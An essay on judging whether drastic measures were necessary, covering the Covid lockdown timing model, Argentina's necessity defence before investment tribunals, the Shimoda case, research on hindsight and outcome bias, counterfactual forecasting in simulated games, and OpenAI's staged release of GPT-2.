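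The Inquiry's best-known figure comes from modelling which suggested that a lockdown one week earlier, on 16 March, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave, a reduction of 48 per cent. Critics object that such models overestimate the effect of the government's order, because people were already changing their behaviour. Some statisticians believe that new infections in England had begun to fall before the lockdown on 23 March, because of the advice issued a week earlier and people's own caution. If so, an order on 16 March would have changed behaviour less than the model assumes, and would have saved fewer lives. The figure also covers only the first wave, so it does not account for any deaths that an earlier lockdown would merely have postponed to the autumn.

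Even if the figure is exactly right, it is not evidence that the country could have avoided a lockdown, because the model's alternative is the same lockdown a week earlier. To test the claim about milder measures, researchers would have to model them from a stated date in late February or early March and justify an estimate of how many people would have followed them.

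## How courts have ruled on whether an emergency measure was the only way

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry could stop at saying that a lockdown might conceivably not have been needed, but a court has to find for one side and give reasons. It also applies a test written before the dispute began, which should keep either side from choosing the meaning of "necessary" that suits it.

The best-known test in international law is Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice had already accepted the main conditions as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. A state that has broken an obligation can plead necessity only if it meets every one of them:

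- The act was "the only way" to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
- The act did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation itself does not exclude the plea.
- The state did not contribute to the emergency.

According to the Commission's commentary, the plea fails if other lawful means were available, "even if they may be more costly or less convenient". This test differs from asking whether the measure was the least drastic one available. Suppose a country can save the town below the cracked dam either by releasing water across a border, in breach of a treaty, or by hiring pumps at fifty times the cost. Releasing the water may well be less drastic, but the plea would fail because the country could have hired the pumps.

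A state that contributed to an emergency can be barred from pleading necessity even if its act was needed. Under a rule like Article 25, a council that had let its dam decay for decades could not plead necessity for clearing the town if its neglect contributed substantially to the emergency.

Few states have met these conditions. Hungary pleaded necessity after it abandoned a dam project on the Danube that it had agreed by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997, partly because Hungary might have dealt with any problems by other means and partly because it had helped bring about the situation. Britain had a better case in 1967, when it bombed the wrecked oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* outside its waters to burn the remaining oil. It had already tried other remedies without success, so nobody had to guess whether they would have worked.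 No country protested, and the case never went to court.

### Argentina's emergency law

In the 1990s Argentina let foreign investors in its gas industry calculate charges in dollars and raise them in line with American producer prices. By December 2001 almost a quarter of the workforce was unemployed and almost half the population lived in poverty. The central bank lost 11 billion dollars in a single quarter, or 40 per cent of its liquid reserves. On 1 December the government limited withdrawals from bank accounts. Riots and looting followed, in which tens of people died, and the president resigned. According to the legal news site Mondaq, Argentina later told tribunals that it had had five presidents in a month.

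On 6 January 2002 Argentina enacted an Emergency Law that officials had drafted in six days. It ended the dollar calculation and the American price adjustment, and froze gas charges. Investors brought claims under a treaty between Argentina and the United States that protects each country's investors in the other. Argentina relied on Article 25 and on the treaty's Article XI, which allows measures "necessary" to maintain public order or protect a state's essential security interests.

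CMS, an American company with shares in a gas pipeline firm, had started its claim before the worst of the crisis. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's case summary, *CMS v. Argentina* (2011), dates the request for arbitration to 26 July 2001. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which administers arbitration between states and foreign investors, sent out the tribunal's award in May 2005.

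The CMS tribunal agreed that the crisis was severe, but not that it amounted to total economic and social collapse. Economists disagreed about the government's measures, and some had suggested alternatives, such as adopting the dollar or subsidising the people and industries worst affected. The tribunal said it was not its task to decide which policy would have been better. It held that the government's measures were not the only ones available, and that Argentine policies going back to the 1980s had contributed substantially to the crisis. It rejected the defence and awarded CMS 133.2 million dollars, according to IISD.

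Another policy counts against necessity only if it would have protected the interest at stake, and the tribunal didn't establish that any of the suggested policies would have. A central bank that had just lost 40 per cent of its liquid reserves, for example, might not have had enough dollars to replace the peso. The award therefore gives historians little evidence that a milder course would have worked.

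In October 2006 another tribunal reached the opposite result in a claim by LG&E, an American company with shares in gas distributors. It held that Argentina had been in a state of necessity from 1 December 2001 until 26 April 2003, and that the investors should bear their own losses from that period. The tribunal confirmed in a later award, published by ICSID, that Argentina was liable outside that period.

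### Where the tribunals parted

| Question | CMS tribunal, 2005 | LG&E tribunal, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| How bad was the crisis? | Severe, but short of total collapse | Bad enough to threaten the collapse of the state |
| Was there another way? | Yes, so the defence fails | There were other ways to draft a recovery plan, but Argentina needed one |
| Had Argentina contributed? | Yes, substantially | The investors had not proved it |
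| Who bears the losses during a state of necessity? | Argentina, even if its plea succeeds | The investors |

The CMS and LG&E tribunals had much the same facts before them but weighed the gravity of the crisis differently. Even the LG&E tribunal, though, accepted that Argentina might have had several possible responses. The most important difference was in how they applied the "only way" test. The CMS tribunal applied it to the measures Argentina actually took. The LG&E tribunal applied it to having an economic recovery package at all, though it added that the package had to work across the board and address public utility charges.

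Whether an act had an alternative can depend on how broadly we describe it. If the mayor's act was clearing the whole town, clearing only the riverside streets was an alternative. If the act was moving people out of danger, both evacuations are versions of it. The CMS tribunal's standard is almost impossible to meet in an economic crisis, because a government nearly always has more than one policy to choose from. The LG&E tribunal's standard is too easy to meet, because a government that had to do something could defend a harsh plan without showing that a gentler one would have failed.

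The tribunals also differed over who bore the burden of proof on Argentina's own contribution to the crisis. A state that pleads necessity normally has to show that it meets the conditions, but the LG&E tribunal expected the investors to prove that Argentina had contributed. Suppose a tribunal thinks there is an even chance that a government's policies were a substantial cause of a crisis. The government loses on this point if it has to disprove that claim and wins if the investors have to prove it, but neither ruling would establish whether the policies were a substantial cause.

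Reinisch (2006), in *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration*, asks whether the split between the CMS and LG&E tribunals was unnecessary. Different arbitrators can't fully explain the split, since Judge Francisco Rezek sat on both tribunals. He is named on the title page of ICSID's *CMS Gas Transmission Company and the Argentine Republic* (2005) and at the end of the LG&E decision.

### An exemption and an excuse

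Argentina asked ICSID to annul the CMS award on the grounds that the tribunal had manifestly exceeded its powers and had failed to state its reasons. In 2007 the annulment committee criticised the tribunal for confusing the treaty's Article XI with Article 25. If Article XI applies, the state has not breached the treaty. Article 25 can excuse a breach, so it matters only once a tribunal has found one.

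An ambulance on an emergency call doesn't break a speed limit that exempts ambulances, but a father who speeds to hospital with a sick child does break it and has to ask a court to excuse him. The CMS tribunal had in effect made Argentina meet the conditions for an excuse when it was claiming an exemption. But an annulment committee can't overturn an award just because the tribunal got the law wrong. The committee upheld one of Argentina's other complaints, but the damages stood. In 2010 a different committee annulled an award to another American company, Sempra, because the tribunal in that case had made the same mistake.

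The tribunal in the third case could draw on this criticism. Continental Casualty, an American insurer, filed its claim in July 2003, and the tribunal issued its award in September 2008, according to IISD's *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2011). In the award, which ICSID published, the tribunal explained that Article 25 is strict because a state can invoke it against almost any international obligation. A clause that two states have written into their own treaty does not have to be as strict. The tribunal also rejected the insurer's argument that "essential security interests" meant only protection from external threats.

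The tribunal then asked whether Argentina had any reasonably available alternatives that would have complied better with the treaty. Tribunals use a similar test in world trade law, where an alternative counts only if the state could actually carry it out and it would achieve the state's aim. Argentina met this test for most of the measures, but not for its restructuring of some treasury bills.

The Continental Casualty test is the most useful of the three approaches for judging other drastic acts, because it requires a critic to name a workable alternative. But the word "reasonably" leaves a lot open. Suppose the Emergency Law had an 80 per cent chance of stopping the collapse, and a programme of subsidies that broke no treaty had a 30 per cent chance. For the CMS tribunal, the existence of the subsidies might have been enough to defeat the defence. For the LG&E tribunal, they might have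 been just another way of drafting the plan. Under the Continental Casualty test, the result would depend on whether a 30 per cent chance was high enough for the subsidies to count as an alternative.

### Harms, chances and hidden buttons

Seth Lazar argues in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* that lawyers and philosophers usually make the mistake of comparing options only by their harm, as if all were equally likely to succeed. He finds this mistake in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires armies choosing between targets with a similar military advantage to attack the one that endangers civilians least. The rule doesn't cover cases where one target offers a greater advantage and the other endangers fewer people. Lazar's method, which compares the risks and harms of two options at a time, can deal with such cases.

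Invented figures can illustrate how this would work for Argentina. Suppose the collapse would do harm worth 100, the Emergency Law would cost investors 10, and the subsidies would cost taxpayers 4. If all losses count equally, the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 + 10 = 30 with the law and 0.7 × 100 + 4 = 74 with the subsidies, so the law passes easily. If the subsidies had a 75 per cent chance of working instead of 30 per cent, the expected harm with them would be 29, and the law would narrowly fail. An arbitrator using this method would have to estimate the chances, which none of the legal tests clearly requires.

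In Lazar's account, however, harm to an attacker counts for less than the same harm to a bystander. If a defender can stop an attacker by shooting her in the arm or the leg, and only the shot at the leg endangers a bystander, he must aim for the arm, even if that would do rather more harm overall. Foreign investors who had not caused the crisis would be more like bystanders than attackers, so their losses should count in full. This gives some support to the CMS tribunal's view that a state should compensate investors even when its plea succeeds.

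Philosophers also disagree about whether to judge a defender by the facts or by the evidence. Lazar cites Judith Jarvis Thomson for the most prominent defence of the fact-relative view and Russell Christopher for a compelling critique of it. The defender who kills because he doesn't know about the button under his desk acts impermissibly on the fact-relative view, though we may excuse him, but if we judge him by the evidence, he is justified and needs no excuse.

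Lazar, who prefers the evidence-relative standard here, argues that killing an attacker can be necessary on the evidence even though we know in advance that almost any attacker could be stopped without being killed. Knowing this in general, he says, doesn't tell the defender how to do it in the case at hand. The same applies to a minister in January 2002, who could be fairly sure that economists would one day identify a better policy without knowing which it was.

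Under the Commission's commentary on Article 25, the peril must be objectively established, and a state's fear that it is possible isn't enough. Some uncertainty about the future is acceptable if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. The commentary is less clear about whether a state must also have known of the alternatives. The LG&E tribunal allowed for time pressure and accepted that officials could not have assessed thousands of utility contracts one by one.

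Lazar considers avoiding the dispute by looking at objective risks instead of beliefs. Throwing a grenade near a bystander is generally very risky, even if nobody gets hurt. But a grenade thrown in exactly the same way, at an attacker standing in the same place, would presumably be harmless every time. He admits he doesn't know how to choose the right description of the act without being arbitrary. The arbitrators in the Argentine cases faced a similar problem when they decided whether the act was one particular law or any recovery plan.

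### The Shimoda case

In 1955 five survivors of the atomic bombings sued the Japanese government in Tokyo because it had waived its citizens' claims against the United States in the 1951 peace treaty. Ryuichi Shimoda, the first named plaintiff, had lost four daughters and a son at Hiroshima. The Tokyo District Court dismissed the case on 7 December 1963. It held that individuals could not claim damages under international law and that American sovereign immunity blocked any claim under domestic law, so the treaty had not taken any rights from the survivors.

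The court also held that both bombings had been illegal. It distinguished between defended cities, which are resisting occupation by land forces, and undefended ones. It considered Hiroshima and Nagasaki undefended, regardless of any anti-aircraft guns, because no enemy army was near. Attackers could lawfully bomb military targets in such cities, even if civilians died incidentally, but they could not bomb indiscriminately. The court reasoned that an atomic bomb aimed only at a military target would still do as much damage as indiscriminate bombing.

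The court's reasoning does not depend on whether Japan would have surrendered without the bombs. The court did consider military necessity, but only in relation to the value of the targets. It accepted that wider bombing could be lawful where military targets were close together and heavily defended, if the other destruction was small compared with the military interest.

Proof that nothing else could have ended the war would not have supplied a general defence either. The International Committee of the Red Cross explains that the laws of war already apply to emergencies, so a state cannot plead necessity under Article 25 unless a rule explicitly allows it. A critic of the bombings can cite Shimoda as authority that they were illegal, but not as evidence that they were unnecessary.

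## Experiments on how people judge past decisions

Judges, historians and inquiry panels almost always know how events ended before they judge the people involved. Psychologists can measure how this knowledge affects judgment by giving two groups the same facts and telling only one of them the outcome.

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) tested whether knowing how an event ended changes how likely people think that ending was. Participants read a short account of the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then judged the probability of four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group was told no ending. Each of the other four groups was told that a different ending had happened, which was true for only one group. People who were told no ending gave a British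 victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told it had happened gave it 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, which never happened, the averages were 21 and 38 per cent.

Knowing the ending also changed which details people thought were relevant. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and they still rated that ending too probable. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was.

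Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias*, repeated that further experiment with 890 people. Those who knew the ending rated it an average of 0.60 standard deviations more probable than those who didn't. This means a typical person who knew the ending gave it a higher probability than about 73 per cent of the people who didn't. In a separate study of 608 people, participants who had heard the first result of a scientific experiment were 0.40 standard deviations more confident that later attempts would agree with it.

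Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the bias on a decision much like the mayor's. One group decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and three quarters of them thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Another group learned that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, and most of them judged the city negligent.

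The same bias can work against people who do take precautions. Once a cracked dam has held, people can easily believe it was always going to hold, which helps explain the preparedness paradox.

### What an outcome can teach

Revising an estimate after learning the outcome isn't always a mistake. Suppose again that you think the crack in the dam is equally likely to be serious, with a one-in-five chance of a breach, or minor, with a one-in-fifty chance. Your overall estimate of a breach is 11 per cent, everyone stays, and the dam breaks.

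In a thousand such evenings, 500 dams would have a serious crack, and 100 of those would break. The other 500 would have a minor crack, and 10 of those would break. So 100 of the 110 broken dams had a serious crack, and the chance that this one did is about 91 per cent. This raises the estimated danger that evening to 0.91 × 20 + 0.09 × 2, or about 18 per cent.

Raising the estimate from 11 to 18 per cent is sound learning about the dam, but raising it to 60 would be a mistake, at least on these figures. It would also be a mistake to blame the mayor for failing to see an 18 per cent danger, because an evidence-relative judgement has to use the 11 per cent supported by the evidence available that evening.

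Fischhoff's first experiment is less conclusive than the later one because participants who were told that the British won might have reasoned that the account had left out some British advantage. In the later experiment, participants had to say what they would have thought without knowing the outcome. That reasoning could not justify their answers, yet they still showed the bias.

### Good decisions that end badly

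Outcome bias affects how people rate a decision, not how they estimate a probability. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey describe a 55-year-old man whose heart condition has forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve his pain and extend his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. In one version the patient recovers, and in the other he dies.

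The doctor knew the same things in both versions, and participants understood that they had all the information he had. Yet across five studies, students judged decisions more favorably when the outcome was good. Most of the students whom Baron and Hershey asked agreed that they shouldn't take outcomes into account, but they still did.

The first of these studies had only 20 participants, who rated many cases each. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The outcome's effect on ratings was 0.77 standard deviations, larger than in the original, and it appeared even among participants who said outcomes should not matter.

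Knowing the outcome can also sway professional reviewers. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. Some read that the harm was temporary, and others read the same case with permanent harm. Changing the harm from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

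A bad outcome can be fair evidence against a decision-maker when we don't know what they knew or how carefully they thought. A mayor who loses a town is more likely to have ignored the engineer's advice than a mayor who doesn't. Baron and Hershey ruled out this reason for judging by the outcome by giving their participants all the information the decision-maker had. Inquiries rarely have all of that information, so they have to work out how much of their criticism is based on the records and how much on the result.

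Baron and Hershey also found that people judging a gamble rated the choice more favorably if the rejected option had turned out badly. In a dispute over necessity, nobody knows how the milder option would have turned out, so each side has to imagine it. People who imagine it failing will probably also think that the decision-makers reasoned well. They may then treat the quality of the reasoning as evidence that the milder option would have failed, even though they rated the reasoning highly because they had already imagined that failure.

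### Almost right

Experts on world politics often have a stake in the answer, unlike students reading about the Gurkhas. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began tracking such experts' predictions in the 1980s, when American specialists were arguing about the future of the Soviet Union. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that almost no one, liberal or conservative, expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's. Afterwards, conservatives said that President Reagan's pressure had forced the change, and liberals said that the failing Soviet economy would have brought it about anyway. The two camps disagreed about whether Reagan's pressure had been necessary, and both were confident in their answers.

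In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock examined how professional observers of world politics react to claims that history nearly went another way. In one study, the experts tended to reject near-miss scenarios that threatened a theory they used to explain the past. For example, someone who thinks that large forces made a war inevitable has reason to dislike the idea that one missed shot would have prevented it.

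In the other study, experts whose predictions had turned out wrong could defend them by arguing that the predicted outcome had nearly happened. For example, someone who had expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union could point out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had almost succeeded. Experts tended to accept arguments of this kind. Both tendencies were stronger in people who disliked ambiguity and preferred simple explanations.

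Rejecting a near miss can be rational, because a theory that has explained many cases well gives us some reason to doubt a story in which a small accident changes everything. Tetlock acknowledges that people can describe the same behaviour as either principled or closed-minded. But it looks bad if experts doubt that small accidents matter when their theory is under threat, then appeal to one when their prediction fails.

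Tetlock's larger study supports the same suspicion. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists and found overconfidence, hindsight bias and self-serving reasoning about counterfactuals. In the interview he says that when experts were 85 per cent confident, they were right roughly 65 to 70 per cent of the time.

People arguing about August 1945 have many chances to fall into the same habit. A defender of the atomic bombings has reason to stress how close the officers' coup of 14 August came to stopping the surrender, because it suggests that even two atomic bombs were barely enough, while a critic has reason to stress how close Japan came to offering terms in July. Either outcome may really have been close, but it is useful to ask whether a person who cites one would accept equally good evidence for the other.

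### Breaking an alternative into parts

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) asked specialists to estimate, for successive dates in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, how likely the crisis was to end peacefully and how likely it was to end in some more violent way. These two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, and when the question about violence was general, their sum was only slightly higher.

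Tetlock and Lebow then divided the violent endings by whether the fighting would have stayed local and whether it would have become nuclear. The specialists judged each type separately. Their probabilities for these types added up to much more than other specialists had given for violence as a whole. With the probability of peace included, the total was far above 100 per cent.

This is the unpacking effect, in which people usually give an event a higher probability when they consider it in parts. A specific scenario is easier to picture, and people don't reduce the other probabilities enough to compensate. Specialists who were comfortable with ambiguity were the most affected, though they had been the least inclined to dismiss unwelcome near misses.

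An invented example shows how unpacking might affect an argument about 1945. A historian puts the chance that Japan would have surrendered before November without the bombs at 40 per cent, and the chance that it would have fought on at 60. A colleague then asks how likely surrender was for each main reason separately. The historian gives 25 per cent to the Soviet attack, 20 to hunger and unrest, 15 to a promise about the emperor and 10 to anything else. These add up to a 70 per cent chance of surrender, which makes the bombs look avoidable. But the historian has learned nothing new about Japan, and still puts the chance of continued war at 60 per cent.

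Scaling the total of 130 back to 100 makes surrender 54 per cent likely. The estimates are then consistent, but we still don't know which answer was nearer the truth. The longer list might have inflated the historian's estimate or reminded the historian of real possibilities. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, found that short lists mislead people too. They showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, sometimes with branches removed. People who saw the shortened diagram gave too little extra weight to "all other problems".

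So critics of a drastic act can make it look avoidable by describing every milder course in detail, even though the detail doesn't make any of them more likely to work. Defenders can make the act look inevitable by describing in detail what actually happened. A reader who learns how each telegram led to the next meeting, and each meeting to the next order, may find it hard to see where anything could have gone differently. Fischhoff's finding that people who know the ending pay more attention to the details that point towards it may explain why.

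A close study of what actually happened doesn't always help defenders of the bombing, though. If a historian traces Japan's shortages of oil and food month by month, surrender starts to look inevitable and the bombs unnecessary. The effect depends largely on which event the historian is trying to explain. A fairer comparison would describe the milder courses and the continued war in equal detail, and require the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent.

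### Luck, relief and prevention

People often take a near miss as reassurance, even though it can be a warning. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA staff and space contractors to assess the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed because of a fault, or survived the fault through a lucky alignment with the sun. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

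In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm that might wreck it. Everyone was told the risk, but those who also heard that earlier rovers had come through similar storms were much more willing to drive on. This difference is hard to defend as learning because participants already knew the odds, although in other cases surviving a storm can be evidence that a machine is sturdier than its designers thought.

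The description of a near miss affects how people respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) compared near misses described as disasters that did not happen with near misses described as disasters that almost happened. People who read the "almost happened" description were more willing to protect themselves. That description would be easy to write for Toddbrook Reservoir, where 800 tonnes of embankment were missing. It is harder to write when a precaution worked so early that there was no visible damage.

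Politicians have little to gain from preventing damage. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending with votes in American counties over the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of later damage.

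This study observed real votes rather than running an experiment, so other differences between the counties could explain part of the result. The government also spent far more on relief, which makes any reward for preparedness harder to detect. But the finding fits the experiments, and this voting pattern could seriously affect later disputes about necessity. A government that gains no votes from early, mild measures has less reason to take them, and may end up in an emergency where only a drastic measure will work and voters can see both the danger and the response.

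### Remedies that researchers have tried

Warning people about hindsight bias seems to do little to reduce it. Kamin and Rachlinski gave some participants instructions like a judge's that explained the danger of judging in hindsight, and these participants were no less likely to call the city negligent.

For *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes and colleagues sent 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Those who were told that a particular diagnosis was correct tended to say they would have found it likely. This hindsight bias was much weaker when they first had to write down a reason why each diagnosis might be right.

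In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked some people for two ways in which an event could have ended differently and others for ten. Those asked for ten found the task hard and became more convinced that the actual ending had been likely, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many alternatives. In the missile crisis study, the researchers supplied the list, so the specialists had no such difficulty, and a longer list made other endings seem more likely. A panel judging a drastic act could therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether it thinks up the alternatives itself or is given a list.

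The most reliable remedy is to judge the decision before learning the outcome, because people can't be biased by an ending they don't know. Every experiment with an uninformed group in effect tests this. A hospital could use the remedy by giving reviewers the patient's notes only up to the time of the decision. It can't be used for Hiroshima, because every qualified historian knows how the war ended. For a new decision, people can record their estimates at the time, including what they expect from the milder options, and compare them with later judgements.

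Training can improve estimates made in advance. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training module that took less than an hour, using forecasting contests held over four years. Trained forecasters were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than untrained ones. Their forecasts could be checked against what happened, so the result doesn't establish that training also improves judgements about courses of action nobody took.

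### Scoring a what-if

Forecasters improve partly because they find out when they were wrong. People who make claims about what would have happened under a different decision never get that feedback, and researchers have tried several ways to compensate for the lack of it.

Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, asked how much a different past would change what experts believe now. They interviewed 15 specialists on relations between the United States and China, read the work of many more, and sorted the opinions into four schools by how aggressive and capable each considered China. They then estimated the probability each school would give to each of five possible futures, such as a Chinese military attack within ten years or useful cooperation with America.

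Scoblic and colleagues then changed one piece of the past at a time. In one version the United States had pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defences, and in another it had never invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. Applying four such changes to the original 20 forecasts produced 80 new ones, most of which differed little from the originals. Among the school most worried about China, better Taiwanese defences reduced the estimated chance of a Chinese attack only from 39 to 32 per cent. The researchers suggest that many supposed turning points didn't matter much, and that both camps had been arguing over the wrong decisions.

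The main weakness is that Scoblic and colleagues estimated each school's probabilities themselves, from its members' statements. Their estimates may have produced some of the agreement they found between the schools. They call the work a pilot, admit that they may have misread the experts, and suggest working more closely with the people whose views they model. Even with perfect estimates, the method would measure whether people's beliefs are consistent, not whether they are true. It could still be useful in a dispute over necessity. Someone who calls a decision disastrous but, when asked, says the present would probably be much the same without it has to change one of those opinions.

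To find out whether what-if claims are accurate, researchers need a world they can rerun. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, set up a programme for this called FOCUS. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA* gave its planned start as July 2018. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explained that agencies constantly draw lessons from what they think would have worked, but that hardly anyone had measured how often such claims are right.

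FOCUS used the computer game Civilization V, in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Tetlock, whose team took part, says the game shares three features that make real history hard to understand: it is complex, early events shape later ones, and chance plays a part. Unlike history, the game also lets researchers check a what-if claim by going back to an earlier turn, changing one decision and seeing what follows.

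Researchers can then score the answers as they would score forecasts. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose someone says there is an 80 per cent chance that the Incas would have stayed at peace if they had built a larger army. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the altered game stays peaceful and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if war breaks out. Lower scores are better, and anyone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

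Few results from FOCUS have been published. IARPA says that hundreds of people made predictions in the programme's simulations and that it improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but gives no figures for the improvement. The programme's archived page from 2020 lists no publications and refers readers to Google Scholar. Scoblic and colleagues say that research in simulated worlds has supported their view that the best forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities, but they give no figures either. There seems to be no public report of the programme's overall scores that would let outsiders check these claims.

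A poster by Widmer (2021) reports a narrower finding from a counterfactual forecasting competition that also used simulated games. Small teams followed a structured method, and each member made several estimates. Combining all the estimates gave better team answers than other methods, including giving more weight to members who had performed well. People's later estimates evidently added information that their first ones lacked. The finding compares ways of combining answers and doesn't show how accurate the answers were.

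*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a more open version built on Freeciv, a free game of the same type. The researchers copy a saved game, change a civilisation's government to a republic or add 500 gold to its treasury, and play on. Forecasters see only a report on the game at turn 60. Most forecasters so far have been AI models, but ten people answered 24 questions about two of the games. Their average forecast scored about as well as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers, though ten people are too few to show much about human ability. The forecasters didn't know how the original game had ended, so hindsight could not mislead them as it misleads a historian.

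Lee and colleagues suggest playing each altered game many times with different random events. This would show how often the same starting point leads to the outcome with and without the act, which nobody can observe for a real war. But Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, unlike real leaders. Tetlock calls it a "leap of faith" to expect that people who learn to reason well about a game will also reason better about the real world. He says that such an improvement would be the real proof that the training works.

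Historians can test some of their reasoning without a simulation. *Predicting The Past* (2026) proposes that they predict in detail what missing evidence would show if it became public, and explain their reasoning. Other scholars could then check the prediction when an archive opens. This would make it harder to adjust a theory after the fact, but there have not yet been enough trials to establish how well it works. The method also suits claims about what leaders knew or planned better than claims about a course they never took.

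## AI models withheld from release: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

AI companies sometimes withhold a finished model because they fear what people would do with it. People judging these decisions in hindsight have more evidence than in most disputes about drastic acts, because the company or a rival often releases the same model, or a similar one, within months. Two much-discussed cases are OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

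GPT-2 was a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It said it wasn't sure that withholding the model was the right decision and called the decision an experiment. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November.

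Holding GPT-2 back was barely a drastic intervention. OpenAI could reverse it at any time, and it mainly hurt researchers and small organisations that couldn't afford to build a copy. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated the cost of a copy from OpenAI's previous model, which had about a tenth as many parameters and had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. Renting eighty processors for a month would cost about 50,000 dollars, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected the first successful copy to take at least a couple of months. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had rebuilt GPT-2.

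### Four questions about GPT-2

OpenAI wanted to prevent people from using GPT-2 for deception and abuse on a large scale. In November OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of how the model might help with spam and phishing.

Withholding the full model can't have contributed much to this after August. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of text from each version. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Anyone who wanted convincing fake text in September could therefore download a version nearly as good. Howard also thought the most likely abuser was a foreign government, which could easily have paid for its own copy at any point.

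The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the engineer Chip Huyen as saying in 2019 that the staged release wasn't particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate. But someone could replicate the model without releasing it. Hugging Face, an AI company, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington explicitly followed OpenAI's approach with their own models. Nobody publicly released a model of the full size until late August, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their copy of GPT-2. OpenAI's restraint may therefore have kept such models from the general public for about six months, though not from a government.

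Even so, judging by what happened after the full release, doing nothing would probably have been enough. A fixed delay of two or three months was also available as a milder option, and would have given people time to prepare. Computer security researchers normally give people such time before they publish the details of a flaw, and Howard thought AI developers should do something similar.

By November, though, OpenAI had another goal, which was to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. It said this was why it had kept to its plan even though other developers had released larger models since August. The last three months of delay are hard to defend as a way to prevent deception, but a shorter delay might not have set as good an example.

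OpenAI's decision was reasonable given what it knew in February, mainly because waiting had only minor drawbacks. Howard, who argued for release, admitted that he didn't know what the company should do. He expected publication to bring malicious use sooner, but he also thought secrecy would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, published a retrospective on GPT-2 five years later, after co-founding Anthropic. He had come to distrust policies based on a very confident prediction of one danger, partly because governments rarely give back powers they have gained. He preferred measures that would be useful in many futures. He still stood by one part of the GPT-2 announcement, its recommendation that governments monitor how AI spreads and what it can do. Such monitoring could also have produced a proper count of misuse, which would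 have helped settle whether the delay was needed.

### After the full release

Critics of withholding GPT-2 can point out that OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and the feared wave of deception didn't come. This is better evidence that the precaution was unnecessary than a safe outcome usually is. If a dam holds after pumping, we learn little about whether it would have held without pumping, but people could use the full GPT-2 once it was released.

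The November release differed somewhat from a release in February, however. By November, larger models were available, so someone planning a disinformation campaign had less reason to choose GPT-2. People had also been hearing about machine-written text for nine months, and OpenAI published a tool for detecting it.

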